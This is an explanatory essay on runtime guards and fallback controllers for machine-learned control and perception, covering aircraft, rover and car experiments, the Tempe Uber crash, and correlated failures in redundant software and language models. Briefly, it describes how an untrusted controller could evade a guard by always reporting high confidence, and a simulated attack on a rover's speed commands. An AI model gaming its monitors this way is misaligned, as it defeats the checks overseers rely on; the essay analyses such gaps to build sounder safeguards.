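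The test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle, with collision-avoidance neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. The guard required a separation of 1,500 feet, and with it the closest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The guard also reduced unnecessary detours. With four aircraft, the networks alone took long detours that kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the guarded aircraft flew closer to their intended paths and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

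These results depend on a guard that can predict accurately and quickly. In the simulations, one system controlled every aircraft and could predict how each would respond. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Without parallel computation, it would run less than four times faster than real time for fifteen, so looking a minute ahead would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft receive new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but the main controller would rarely control them.

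### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex pattern on two physical machines. In both, a single chip ran two isolated virtual computers. The neural network ran on one, with no direct connection to the motors. The guard and the fallback ran on the other, which controlled the motors.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller moves the arm to keep the rod upright. The guard used the angles and speeds to calculate an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The guard switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when it fell to 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might have alternated rapidly and made the pendulum unstable.

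When someone pushed the rod, the network began to lose control of it. The guard switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. The guard also switched to the fallback if the network's output was late. This mattered because the slowest of 10,000 round trips between the two virtual computers took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

The guard checked only the pendulum's current state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. The guard should have predicted the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues left this out because computing time was scarce and their estimate of the region was cautious. The omission caused no failure in their tests, but it meant they could not guarantee that the pendulum would stay recoverable.

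The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its network received distances from a LiDAR, which measures them with laser light. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The guard slowed the rover where necessary, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without hitting anything.

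Nesti and colleagues tested the stopping distances for obstacles ahead at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They made the zones at the sides smaller, because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network's output could never exceed 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still avoided the walls in the run they report, but safety at the sides depended partly on the controller, which the design was supposed to treat as untrusted.

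Both experiments show that the pattern can work on real hardware, but they had only a few runs each, so they can't establish a failure rate.

### When safety doesn't depend on the controller

In a September 2026 preprint, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues ask when a guard's guarantee holds for every possible controller. They start with a common design whose guarantee fails for some controllers.

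In that design, the guard tests each proposed action separately. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. After a rejection, the controller proposes another action, and it carries out the first one that passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the tests make errors independently, the chance that one gets through in k tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The probability is 5% for one try, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, because many planners generate a batch of candidates and use whichever passes. Every extra candidate is another chance for the guard to make a mistake.

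The figures change if the tests aren't independent. If they all fail together, perhaps because they use the same wrong distance reading, the risk stays at 5% however often the controller tries. If their errors never coincide, the risk is 50% after 10 tries and reaches 100% after 20. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for the second case, where the risk is highest. With up to 10 tries, cutting the error rate to 0.5% per test would keep the total risk to at most 5%.

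Wan and colleagues propose a more general solution, in which the guard certifies a whole set of actions at once, which in the car example might be "any braking of 2.5 m/s² or more". The guard has failed if the set contains even one unsafe action. Otherwise, the controller can propose any number of actions without adding risk, because the guard only lets through those in the set.

They prove that the probability of this failure equals the probability that the worst possible controller gets an unsafe action carried out. The argument is short. Whenever the set contains an unsafe action, a controller that knows everything could choose it. Whenever it doesn't, no controller can do harm by choosing. (They call an action unsafe here if it lacks a certificate that the system can stay safe afterwards, so carrying one out doesn't always lead to an accident.)

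For a whole run of many steps, the probability of violating the safety rule is at most:

Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the system's true state ever falls outside the range the guard has estimated. εₜ is the probability that at step t the guard certifies an action that isn't safe for every state in that range. η is the probability that the design was wrong, for instance because the fallback doesn't work as its designers calculated.

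Suppose Γ and η are both 10⁻⁴ for an hour of driving, and ε is 10⁻⁶ for each check. At ten checks a second, the car makes 36,000 checks in an hour, so their errors add up to 0.036, far more than Γ and η combined. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the guard compute the set by a fixed rule with no random element, which can reduce ε to zero and the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is still far above the 10⁻⁹ that aviation requires. Reaching that level would take better sensing and stronger evidence for the fallback, rather than better mathematics in the guard.

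The result depends on several conditions, the most important being that the controller can reach the actuators only through the guard. Knight Capital's checks would have failed this condition because its router created the bad orders after the checks had run. The controller also must not be able to widen the set the guard allows. Wan and colleagues give the example of a guard that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reported high confidence would then never be checked.

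The design certificate and the state estimate also have to hold however the controller behaves, and statistics that engineers collected while one particular controller was running may not be enough to show that they do. The proof covers only a single guard, so engineers would have to redo the analysis for several guards on separate actuators.

A second theorem concerns situations that the guard's sensors can't tell apart. The preprint is labeled "Draft v0.5" and reports no experiments. It also doesn't explain how to determine which actions are safe, which is usually the hardest part. But the selection problem is simple arithmetic, and designers should take it seriously even if later versions change the rest.

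### Too many rescues

A guard has to allow for the worst case, so it will often intervene when nothing would have gone wrong. If engineers set the car's guard for a wet road, it brakes at 90 metres on dry days too, when 50 or 60 would do. Such a car might be unusable in traffic. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safe sets engineers can compute for complex machines are often much smaller than the largest possible ones. Better sensing helps, because if sensors show that the road is dry, the guard can let the car get closer before braking.

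Frequent rescues also reduce safety. Suppose a guard and its fallback fail once in 1,000 demands. A failure would then occur on average once in 10,000 years with a pilot who needs rescuing every ten years, but once in less than three years with a learned controller that needs rescuing every day. The bound by Wan and colleagues avoids this problem only because η must cover the worst possible controller, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. Few engineers will have such worst-case evidence for their fallback, so the quality of the learned controller still matters in practice.

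### No safe fallback

Hobbs and colleagues list a stopped car, a circling aeroplane and a spacecraft in a safe orbit as states in which a fallback can keep a system safe. But the aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel, and a car can't stop safely everywhere.

One component's fallback may also be safe only if another component switches to its own fallback at the same time. When the battery guard in Phan and colleagues' rover sends it back to the charging station, the navigation software has to switch to retracing the rover's path, because its normal mode may use too much energy on the way back. In a machine with many learned components, engineers would have to work out all such combinations.

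Black-Box Simplex works without a verified fallback controller, but it still needs a safe state for the system to end in. If no plan leads to such a state, the guard has no safe plan to store.

### Complexity and unspecified hazards

The argument for containment depends on the guard being simpler than the controller. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues' guard used one processor core and a small real-time operating system. On the rover, the guard's side needed two cores, Linux, a large robotics software package and the suppliers' ready-made drivers. The robotics software sometimes behaved unexpectedly, which Nesti and colleagues attributed to its intricate code. The neural network had only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The only apparent reason to trust the larger system more is that engineers can read its code. Nesti and colleagues accept that their design adds "non-negligible complexity",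 but they think the gain in safety justifies it.

A guard also protects against only the hazards someone has specified. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, so its developers had to build a separate system for collisions between aircraft. The rover's guard has rules about distance to obstacles but none about stairs going down.

Learned controllers make such omissions more dangerous, because they can find actions that no engineer thought to forbid. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda, still recommends a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, but it lists writing adequate specifications as an unsolved problem. For a delivery robot, "do not hit anyone" is fairly easy to turn into distances and speeds, but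 "do not block a wheelchair ramp" is much harder, because the guard would first have to recognise a ramp.

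## What if the learned component does the sensing?

A guard can stop a delivery robot from blocking a wheelchair ramp only if something recognises the ramp. If a learned component does this and makes an error, the guard can approve a dangerous action even though its own logic is correct. For example, the car that needs 50 metres to stop might be 40 metres from a wall when a neural network estimates from camera images that the wall is 90 metres away. The guard compares 90 with 50 and lets the car continue, and the car hits the wall.

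Qantas 72 showed that conventional aircraft have a similar weakness. Engineers can at least fit an aircraft with several instruments that measure its angle of attack, but no instrument directly measures whether a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian.

### Guards with and without learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the idea that anything that acts effectively in the world needs a model of it, and they divide this model into two parts. The local model records what is currently around the system, which for a car means the road layout, the signs and the positions of other road users. The domain model describes how these things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and build a verified guard on it, but the guard will be only as good as the local model it uses.

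They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning at all. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that a learned system flies inside a geofence, a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system determines the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays outside. The learned system may have misread everything its cameras saw, but the guard uses none of that. Many robots can work inside "virtual cages" of the same kind. (A geofence protects people outside it. It does nothing to prevent a collision with another aircraft inside.)

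An "unassuredly guarded" system has a guard that itself depends on machine learning, usually for perception. Most autonomous road driving falls into this class. The guard may check every manoeuvre against a verified physics model, but it relies on a neural network to locate pedestrians.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some published guards for self-driving cars use the same local model as the system they check. Examples are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for avoiding unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks planned trajectories against Chinese traffic law. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, these guards miss the pedestrian too.

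### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds, never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. It had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failure. The NTSB reconstructed what the driving system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
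|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

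Bloomfield and Rushby write that the system never established a trajectory for her. According to the NTSB's table, the system did predict paths, but none crossed the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, except that it at one point registered a stationary object partly in the car's lane.

Two design decisions explain this. The system predicted an object's path partly from its class, so it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and an "other" object would stay where it was. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the class changed, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history. The system could have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its designers had not built it to account for pedestrians crossing away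 from a crosswalk.

A guard that used the same local model wouldn't have helped. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the model contained a vehicle travelling along the next lane, so driving on at 45 mph was a sensible response. The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact and needed only about 42 metres to stop, even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

By the time the local model predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres away. Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the crash. In that situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

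Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking whether the remaining one was paying attention.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

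Volvo was not a neutral party, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided it or slowed down considerably. The Volvo system also had to recognise pedestrians, but it had the advantage of doing so independently of Uber's perception system.

Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run at the same time. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

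### Why engineers can't just verify the perception

One alternative is to prove that the network recognizes images correctly. Much of the research on this concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an image should not change the network's answer. An attacker can make a network misread a traffic sign by putting a few stickers on it. The National Academies committee reported in 2025 that on one well-established benchmark, networks had not achieved much more than 70% accuracy under such attacks.

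Methods that guarantee robustness work only for fairly small networks and narrow kinds of input change. Bloomfield and Rushby add that robustness is not really what a car needs. A network that calls a pedestrian a bicycle in all lighting conditions is robust but wrong. To prove the network correct, engineers would need a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, which nobody has.

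### The limit on guards that can't tell two situations apart

Suppose a car approaches a brown shape on the road. It could be an empty cardboard box, which the car can safely drive over, or a concrete block, which it can't. The second theorem of Wan and colleagues limits how well any guard can handle such a case. It uses three quantities:

- ᾱ is the highest acceptable probability that the guard permits an unsafe action when the shape is a block.
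- β is the probability that the guard refuses to let the car hold its speed when the shape is a box.
- δ measures how different the two situations look to the guard. It is the largest difference, over all possible events in the sensor data, between the event's probability with a block and with a box. If δ is 0, the data can't distinguish them at all. If it is 1, they never look alike.

The theorem states that:

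ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

If ᾱ is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, β must be at least 0.89, so the guard must intervene at least 89% of the time when the car could drive on over a harmless box.

When the shape is a block, the guard may permit the car to hold its speed at most 1% of the time. The guard's decision depends only on its data and perhaps random choices. Replacing the block with a box changes the probability of any event in that data by at most 10 percentage points. The guard can therefore permit holding speed at most 1% + 10% = 11% of the time when the shape is a box.

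| Difference in the data (δ) | Most often the guard can accept a harmless box (ᾱ = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 91% |

The limit holds for every decision rule, however clever. A better network can help only by preserving more of what the sensors captured.

Taking more readings can help, but perhaps not fast enough. For sensors with independent, normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ grows at most with the square root of the number of readings. If the box and the block differ by a tenth of the noise in each reading, δ after T readings is at most 0.05 × √T. Reaching 0.9 would take at least 324 readings, or 32 seconds at ten per second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 650 metres. If no available view distinguishes the two, δ stays at zero regardless of the number of readings.

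This doesn't mean that cars can't drive safely past brown shapes. Wan and colleagues describe three ways around the limit:

- Engineers can rule out one of the situations in advance, for instance by fencing the road.
- The guard can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as changing lanes.
- If no such action exists, the fallback can take over.

The National Academies committee recommends similar caution. If a vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down as it approaches, which is safer in itself and gives the cameras a better view.

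Nobody knows δ for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" across all the streets of a city, but the theorem still shows why tuning a guard's threshold only trades missed hazards for false alarms. Uber's one-second delay was meant to reduce false alarms, but it left less time to brake.

### Simpler sensors beside the learned ones

If the learned perception can't be trusted, the guard can use a separate sensor with an easier task. Detecting whether anything solid is in the way doesn't require identifying the object.

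Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues built such a guard for an automated parcel van (*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, 2023). The guard uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate the area the van would cover while braking. If the lidar finds an obstacle inside this area, the guard triggers an emergency stop. A separate check measures how sharp the camera images are and stops the van if they are too blurred. After a stop, the van can't move off until a human driver, who may be supervising it remotely, chooses a new driving mode.

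On a test track, a full-size vehicle drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h, and the guard stopped it at least one metre short. The vehicle also drove several laps without a false stop. But the team had adjusted the guard's settings until they produced these results, and it reported no failure rate. The team did not test moving obstacles, so we can't tell from these trials what the guard would have done in Tempe.

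Even this simple question was hard to answer. The lidar produced points where there was nothing, and the software couldn't always separate the road surface from objects on it. The team filtered out small groups of points to prevent false stops, but this might also remove a small real obstacle. The "camera validator" has a narrower purpose than its name suggests. It can detect leaves on the lens, but a sharp image of a pedestrian passes whether or not the network recognises her.

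Emergency braking in ordinary cars is the most familiar guard of this type, though some versions use learned perception themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it is enough for a self-driving car. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Forward collisions are also only part of the problem, since a US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Some harms don't involve a collision, such as the dozens of cases San Francisco has reported in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

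They also present the opposite view, that a small set of simple guards might cover many causes of accidents without identifying them, because in the last second a car can essentially only brake or swerve. This seems right for crashes that the car can still avoid that late, but someone would still have to show that the guards choose the correct response.

In another approach, the learned system provides evidence that a simple guard can check. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe one such design, Certified Control, by Jackson and colleagues, in which the main controller sends a certificate with each action. The certificate might contain lidar data that supports the claim that the road ahead is clear. The guard lets the action through only if the certificate passes its check. The complex system does the difficult work of finding the evidence, and the guard does the easier work of checking it.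 But the guard must verify the evidence itself. If it relies on the controller's confidence instead, it is open to the loophole that Wan and colleagues warn about.

### A second, more cautious model of the world

Simple guards tend to react late and brake hard. To make this happen less often, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second perception system that builds a cruder local model. The main system has to distinguish cars from cyclists and detect where pedestrians are looking, because it must predict what they will do. The second system could label each of them simply as an "object" and surround it with a generous safety box.

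They give an example of a car with three layers. The main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect an unknown obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. The cautious system also detects an unknown obstruction, but early enough to change lanes. The car can do this without determining whether the main system was right, so it avoids the limit in the theorem.

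Bloomfield and Rushby intend the cruder model to reduce how often the emergency guard has to act. They don't claim that it is reliable enough to guarantee safety. It may use machine learning too, and they find it hard to give credible assurance even for such a simple model. Using two models also causes false alarms, because they will sometimes disagree about a harmless scene.

Engineers can also keep one model and allow for its errors. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. Engineers assume that each estimate is off by at most a known amount, calculate every state the vehicle could reach with errors up to that size, and accept the design only if all those states are safe. In the wall example, a vehicle that would brake at 50 metres with a perfect sensor would brake at a reported distance of 60 metres if the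 estimate could be off by up to 10 metres.

A simulation of a small racing car used this method to divide limited computing power among several networks. Using larger networks for the estimates that mattered most for safety, such as the car's sideways position, kept the car closer to its intended path than a poor allocation did, even with less total computing power.

This works for quantities such as distance if someone can justify the bound, but not for a pedestrian whom the network never reports, because there is no estimate to add a margin to. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of quantities. Wan and colleagues calculate that if each of 13 estimates has a 95% chance of lying within its margin, and the errors are independent, all 13 do so only 51% of the time. A guard that relied on all 13 margins would therefore be using at least one estimate outside its margin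 about half the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network usually produces an output even when its input is unlike anything in its training data. The National Academies committee therefore wants every learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. The car could then slow down, stop or hand over to a simpler system.

One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Because it is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar data badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a detector of this kind for lidar data that reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method. They note that a powerful autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies so well that the detector misses them. A newer design that addresses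 this problem scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means every anomaly gets a higher anomaly rating than every normal input.

The detectors are less suited to this purpose than these scores suggest. The lidar test used obstacle-like anomalies that researchers had inserted into recorded data, and real anomalies may look different. Also, at ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal images would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Many would occur in clusters, but a car that braked for each cluster would still be unusable.

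More fundamentally, engineers can't fully test a novelty detector before they use it. According to the National Academies committee, networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. If every lorry in the training images is upright, the network is unlikely to learn to represent which way up a lorry is. An overturned lorry may then produce an internal representation much like that of a familiar object, and a detector that checks for unusual representations would miss it.

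Engineers can test a detector on unfamiliar objects by keeping some kinds of object out of the training data. If they hold back all images of electric scooters and the detector flags 95% of them, that is useful evidence about scooters. Using it to predict performance on the next new object assumes that the held-back objects are typical of the unfamiliar objects the detector will meet later. The committee concludes that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Collecting more unfamiliar objects doesn't solve the problem, because developers will usually want to add them to the training data, which makes them unusable for this test.

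Bloomfield and Rushby describe a different kind of alarm, based on failed predictions. Suppose a car has been following another vehicle, which suddenly disappears from the car's local model. Vehicles don't vanish, so a slower reasoning process looks for an explanation, such as a white lorry that is blocking the view and that the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds. The system adds this possible lorry to its model, looks for further evidence and changes lanes in the meantime. This could catch some errors that a comparison with training data would miss, but only if the system had made a correct prediction beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby think an architecture of this kind deserves modest confidence at best.

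The committee also wants developers to keep collecting the novelties their systems encounter, retrain on them and adapt the control software. That should make the next version safer, but it doesn't protect people the first time a system encounters a novelty.

### Narrowing the domain or changing the task

Learned perception is easier when fewer situations can arise. A developer might allow a car to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. The car then has to detect when it has left this operating domain. Satellite navigation can determine whether it is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require another learned component, which makes its own errors. The National Academies committee advises developers to train this detector on examples from all around the edge of the domain, and to have an independent team collect the test data.

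A narrow domain doesn't help if an ordinary hazard remains inside it. In Tempe, Uber's system could drive only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and the crash happened well within this operating domain. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into smaller pieces, called micro-ODDs, and giving each its own simple guard. In dense traffic, the guard might use forward radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it might process camera images without machine learning to look further ahead, and slow the car early. A detector selects the guard for the current conditions. They think this detector's task is simple enough for engineers to assure, perhaps without any machine learning. The proposal looks sensible, but they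 offer no test results, and an error in the detector would select the wrong guard.

Changing the task can remove the need for learned perception. An automated shuttle bus has to recognise pedestrians and cars if it shares the road, but not if it runs on an isolated track. The shuttle on the track is less impressive as AI, but probably much safer.

A network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images would be a middle case. A guard could compare the aircraft's satellite navigation position with a surveyed map and brake before a wheel leaves the pavement. At 10 m/s with a heading error of 3 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. Braking to a stop at 2 m/s² takes five seconds, during which it drifts another 1.3 metres.

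If the navigation error never exceeds one metre, the guard must act when the outer wheel appears to be 2.3 metres from the edge. The outer wheel of a centred aircraft is five metres from the edge, so this leaves plenty of room. If the navigation error could reach five metres, the guard would stop even a centred aircraft. So the independent sensor can be simple, but it has to be accurate enough for the task. This guard also wouldn't detect a fuel truck on the taxiway.

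Costello and Xu's design for naval aircraft, which Aniculaesei and colleagues summarise, follows the same pattern. A monitor uses the current and projected states of the aircraft to determine whether the aircraft will leave the envelope in which autonomous behaviour is allowed. If so, the monitor switches to conventional, deterministic guidance. As with the geofence, this works because the boundary depends on position and movement, which conventional instruments can measure.

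### When one network does everything

The driving systems described so far have an interface between sensing and control logic, usually a list of objects with positions and predicted paths. In a system trained end to end, a single network turns sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands without this interface, just as the tank network went straight from image to valve position.

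This design has a stronger case than a safety engineer may expect. A hand-designed interface can discard information the system needs, as happened in Tempe. Uber's engineers had designed path prediction to depend on an object's class and to erase the object's history when its class changed. A network trained as a whole could learn to use any information that helps it drive, such as an object's steady sideways movement, whether or not the object has been classified. This approach also spares developers from specifying each part. The National Academies committee's example of a typical modular design has eight vision components in its perception subsystem alone, and the committee wants training data, calibrated uncertainty and a novelty detector for each learned component.

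But the interface also allowed investigators to understand the crash. The NTSB could reconstruct the changing classifications second by second because the system recorded them, and Uber could then correct the rule that erased the history. With an end-to-end network, investigators would have the images and the resulting commands, but much less evidence of how one led to the other. Engineers could retrain the network on similar scenes, but they would have no rule to correct and would find it hard to establish how widely the improvement applied.

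Developers can train such a network to display the objects it detects as well as drive. This gives them something to inspect again, but the driving may not depend on what is displayed. The network could display a pedestrian and still choose a trajectory that doesn't account for her. A guard could use the displayed objects to reject that trajectory. But if the network failed to detect the pedestrian, she would probably be missing from the display, and the trajectory probably wouldn't account for her either.

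A guard with its own sensors loses much less. It checks the final trajectory against its own local model, so it doesn't need an interface inside the driving network. The parcel van's guard developed from a concept that Grieser and colleagues had applied to end-to-end driving in 2020, and its lidar check would work the same way whether or not the driving system was end-to-end. End-to-end training therefore most weakens systems whose guards rely on the main system's perception, and those guards already offered little protection against perception errors. A developer who gives up the interface needs independent sensing instead. The van's tests, run at walking to cycling speed with stationary obstacles, don't come close to showing that such sensing is good enough for a city street.

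## Does redundancy work when the redundant parts are learned?

A developer who can't show that one learned perception system is good enough for a city street might add a second. If each misses one hazard in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will miss the same hazard only once in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same calculation and call it simplistic. Process-plant engineers already correct it for hardware by assuming that a few per cent of failures have a shared cause. That share can be far larger for software and trained networks. Two copies of one network always make the same mistake on the same image, so a second channel is useful only if its design is different, and even different designs may fail on the same inputs.

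### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority result. Engineers hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. They agreed not to discuss the work. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

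The programs were good, failing on average in about 700 of a million cases, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 cases.

Some pairs failed together much more often than that tenfold excess suggests. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

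The shared mistakes were ordinary. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them.

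The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that other programs might behave differently, and that their result did not make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misstating what the experiment did.

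### Some inputs are hard for every version

People who never meet can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on x. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and over all inputs:

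average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the joint failure probability would equal the squared average, and the variance is the excess over that value. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is Eckhardt and Lee's condition for independent failures.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the other 1% each make any given version fail half the time. One version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1% × ½ × ½ = 0.25%, a hundred times as often. Once one version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version fails half the time instead of once in 200.

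Majority voting among three versions can do even worse. The table keeps 1% of inputs hard and changes how often a version fails on them:

| Chance that a version fails on a hard input | One version fails | Both of two fail | Most of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.028% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 0.49% | 0.78% |

A majority vote among three versions helps only on inputs that most versions get right. If half of versions fail on an input, the vote is no better than a single version, and if more than half fail, it is worse. One-out-of-two voting, used in process plant shutdown systems, avoids this problem by letting either channel trigger a stop, but it causes more false stops.

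The model carries over to trained networks if we consider all the networks that developers might plausibly train and let θ(x) be the share that fail on x. The value of θ probably varies a lot between inputs. It is likely to be high for a pedestrian half hidden behind a van in heavy rain, who is hard to see and probably rare in every developer's training data.

### Programs written by language models

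Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and two groups have used them to repeat the old experiment. The programs are conventional code, not learned components, but their errors show whether different models make different mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to coding agents built on 23 models. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case screening. In a further million cases, there were 429 in which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

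Majority voting still cut the average failure rate by about two-thirds, from 387 failures in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful, and the reduction is worth having when versions are cheap to produce. But if the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed less than once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate several hundredfold.

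*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the proportion fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

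### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

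This matters for any design that detects faults by comparing two channels, like the halves of an Airbus flight control computer, because the comparison misses an error when both channels give the same wrong answer. Buying from two suppliers doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

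Better models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that allows for agreement by chance. This correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, are still both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different network architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

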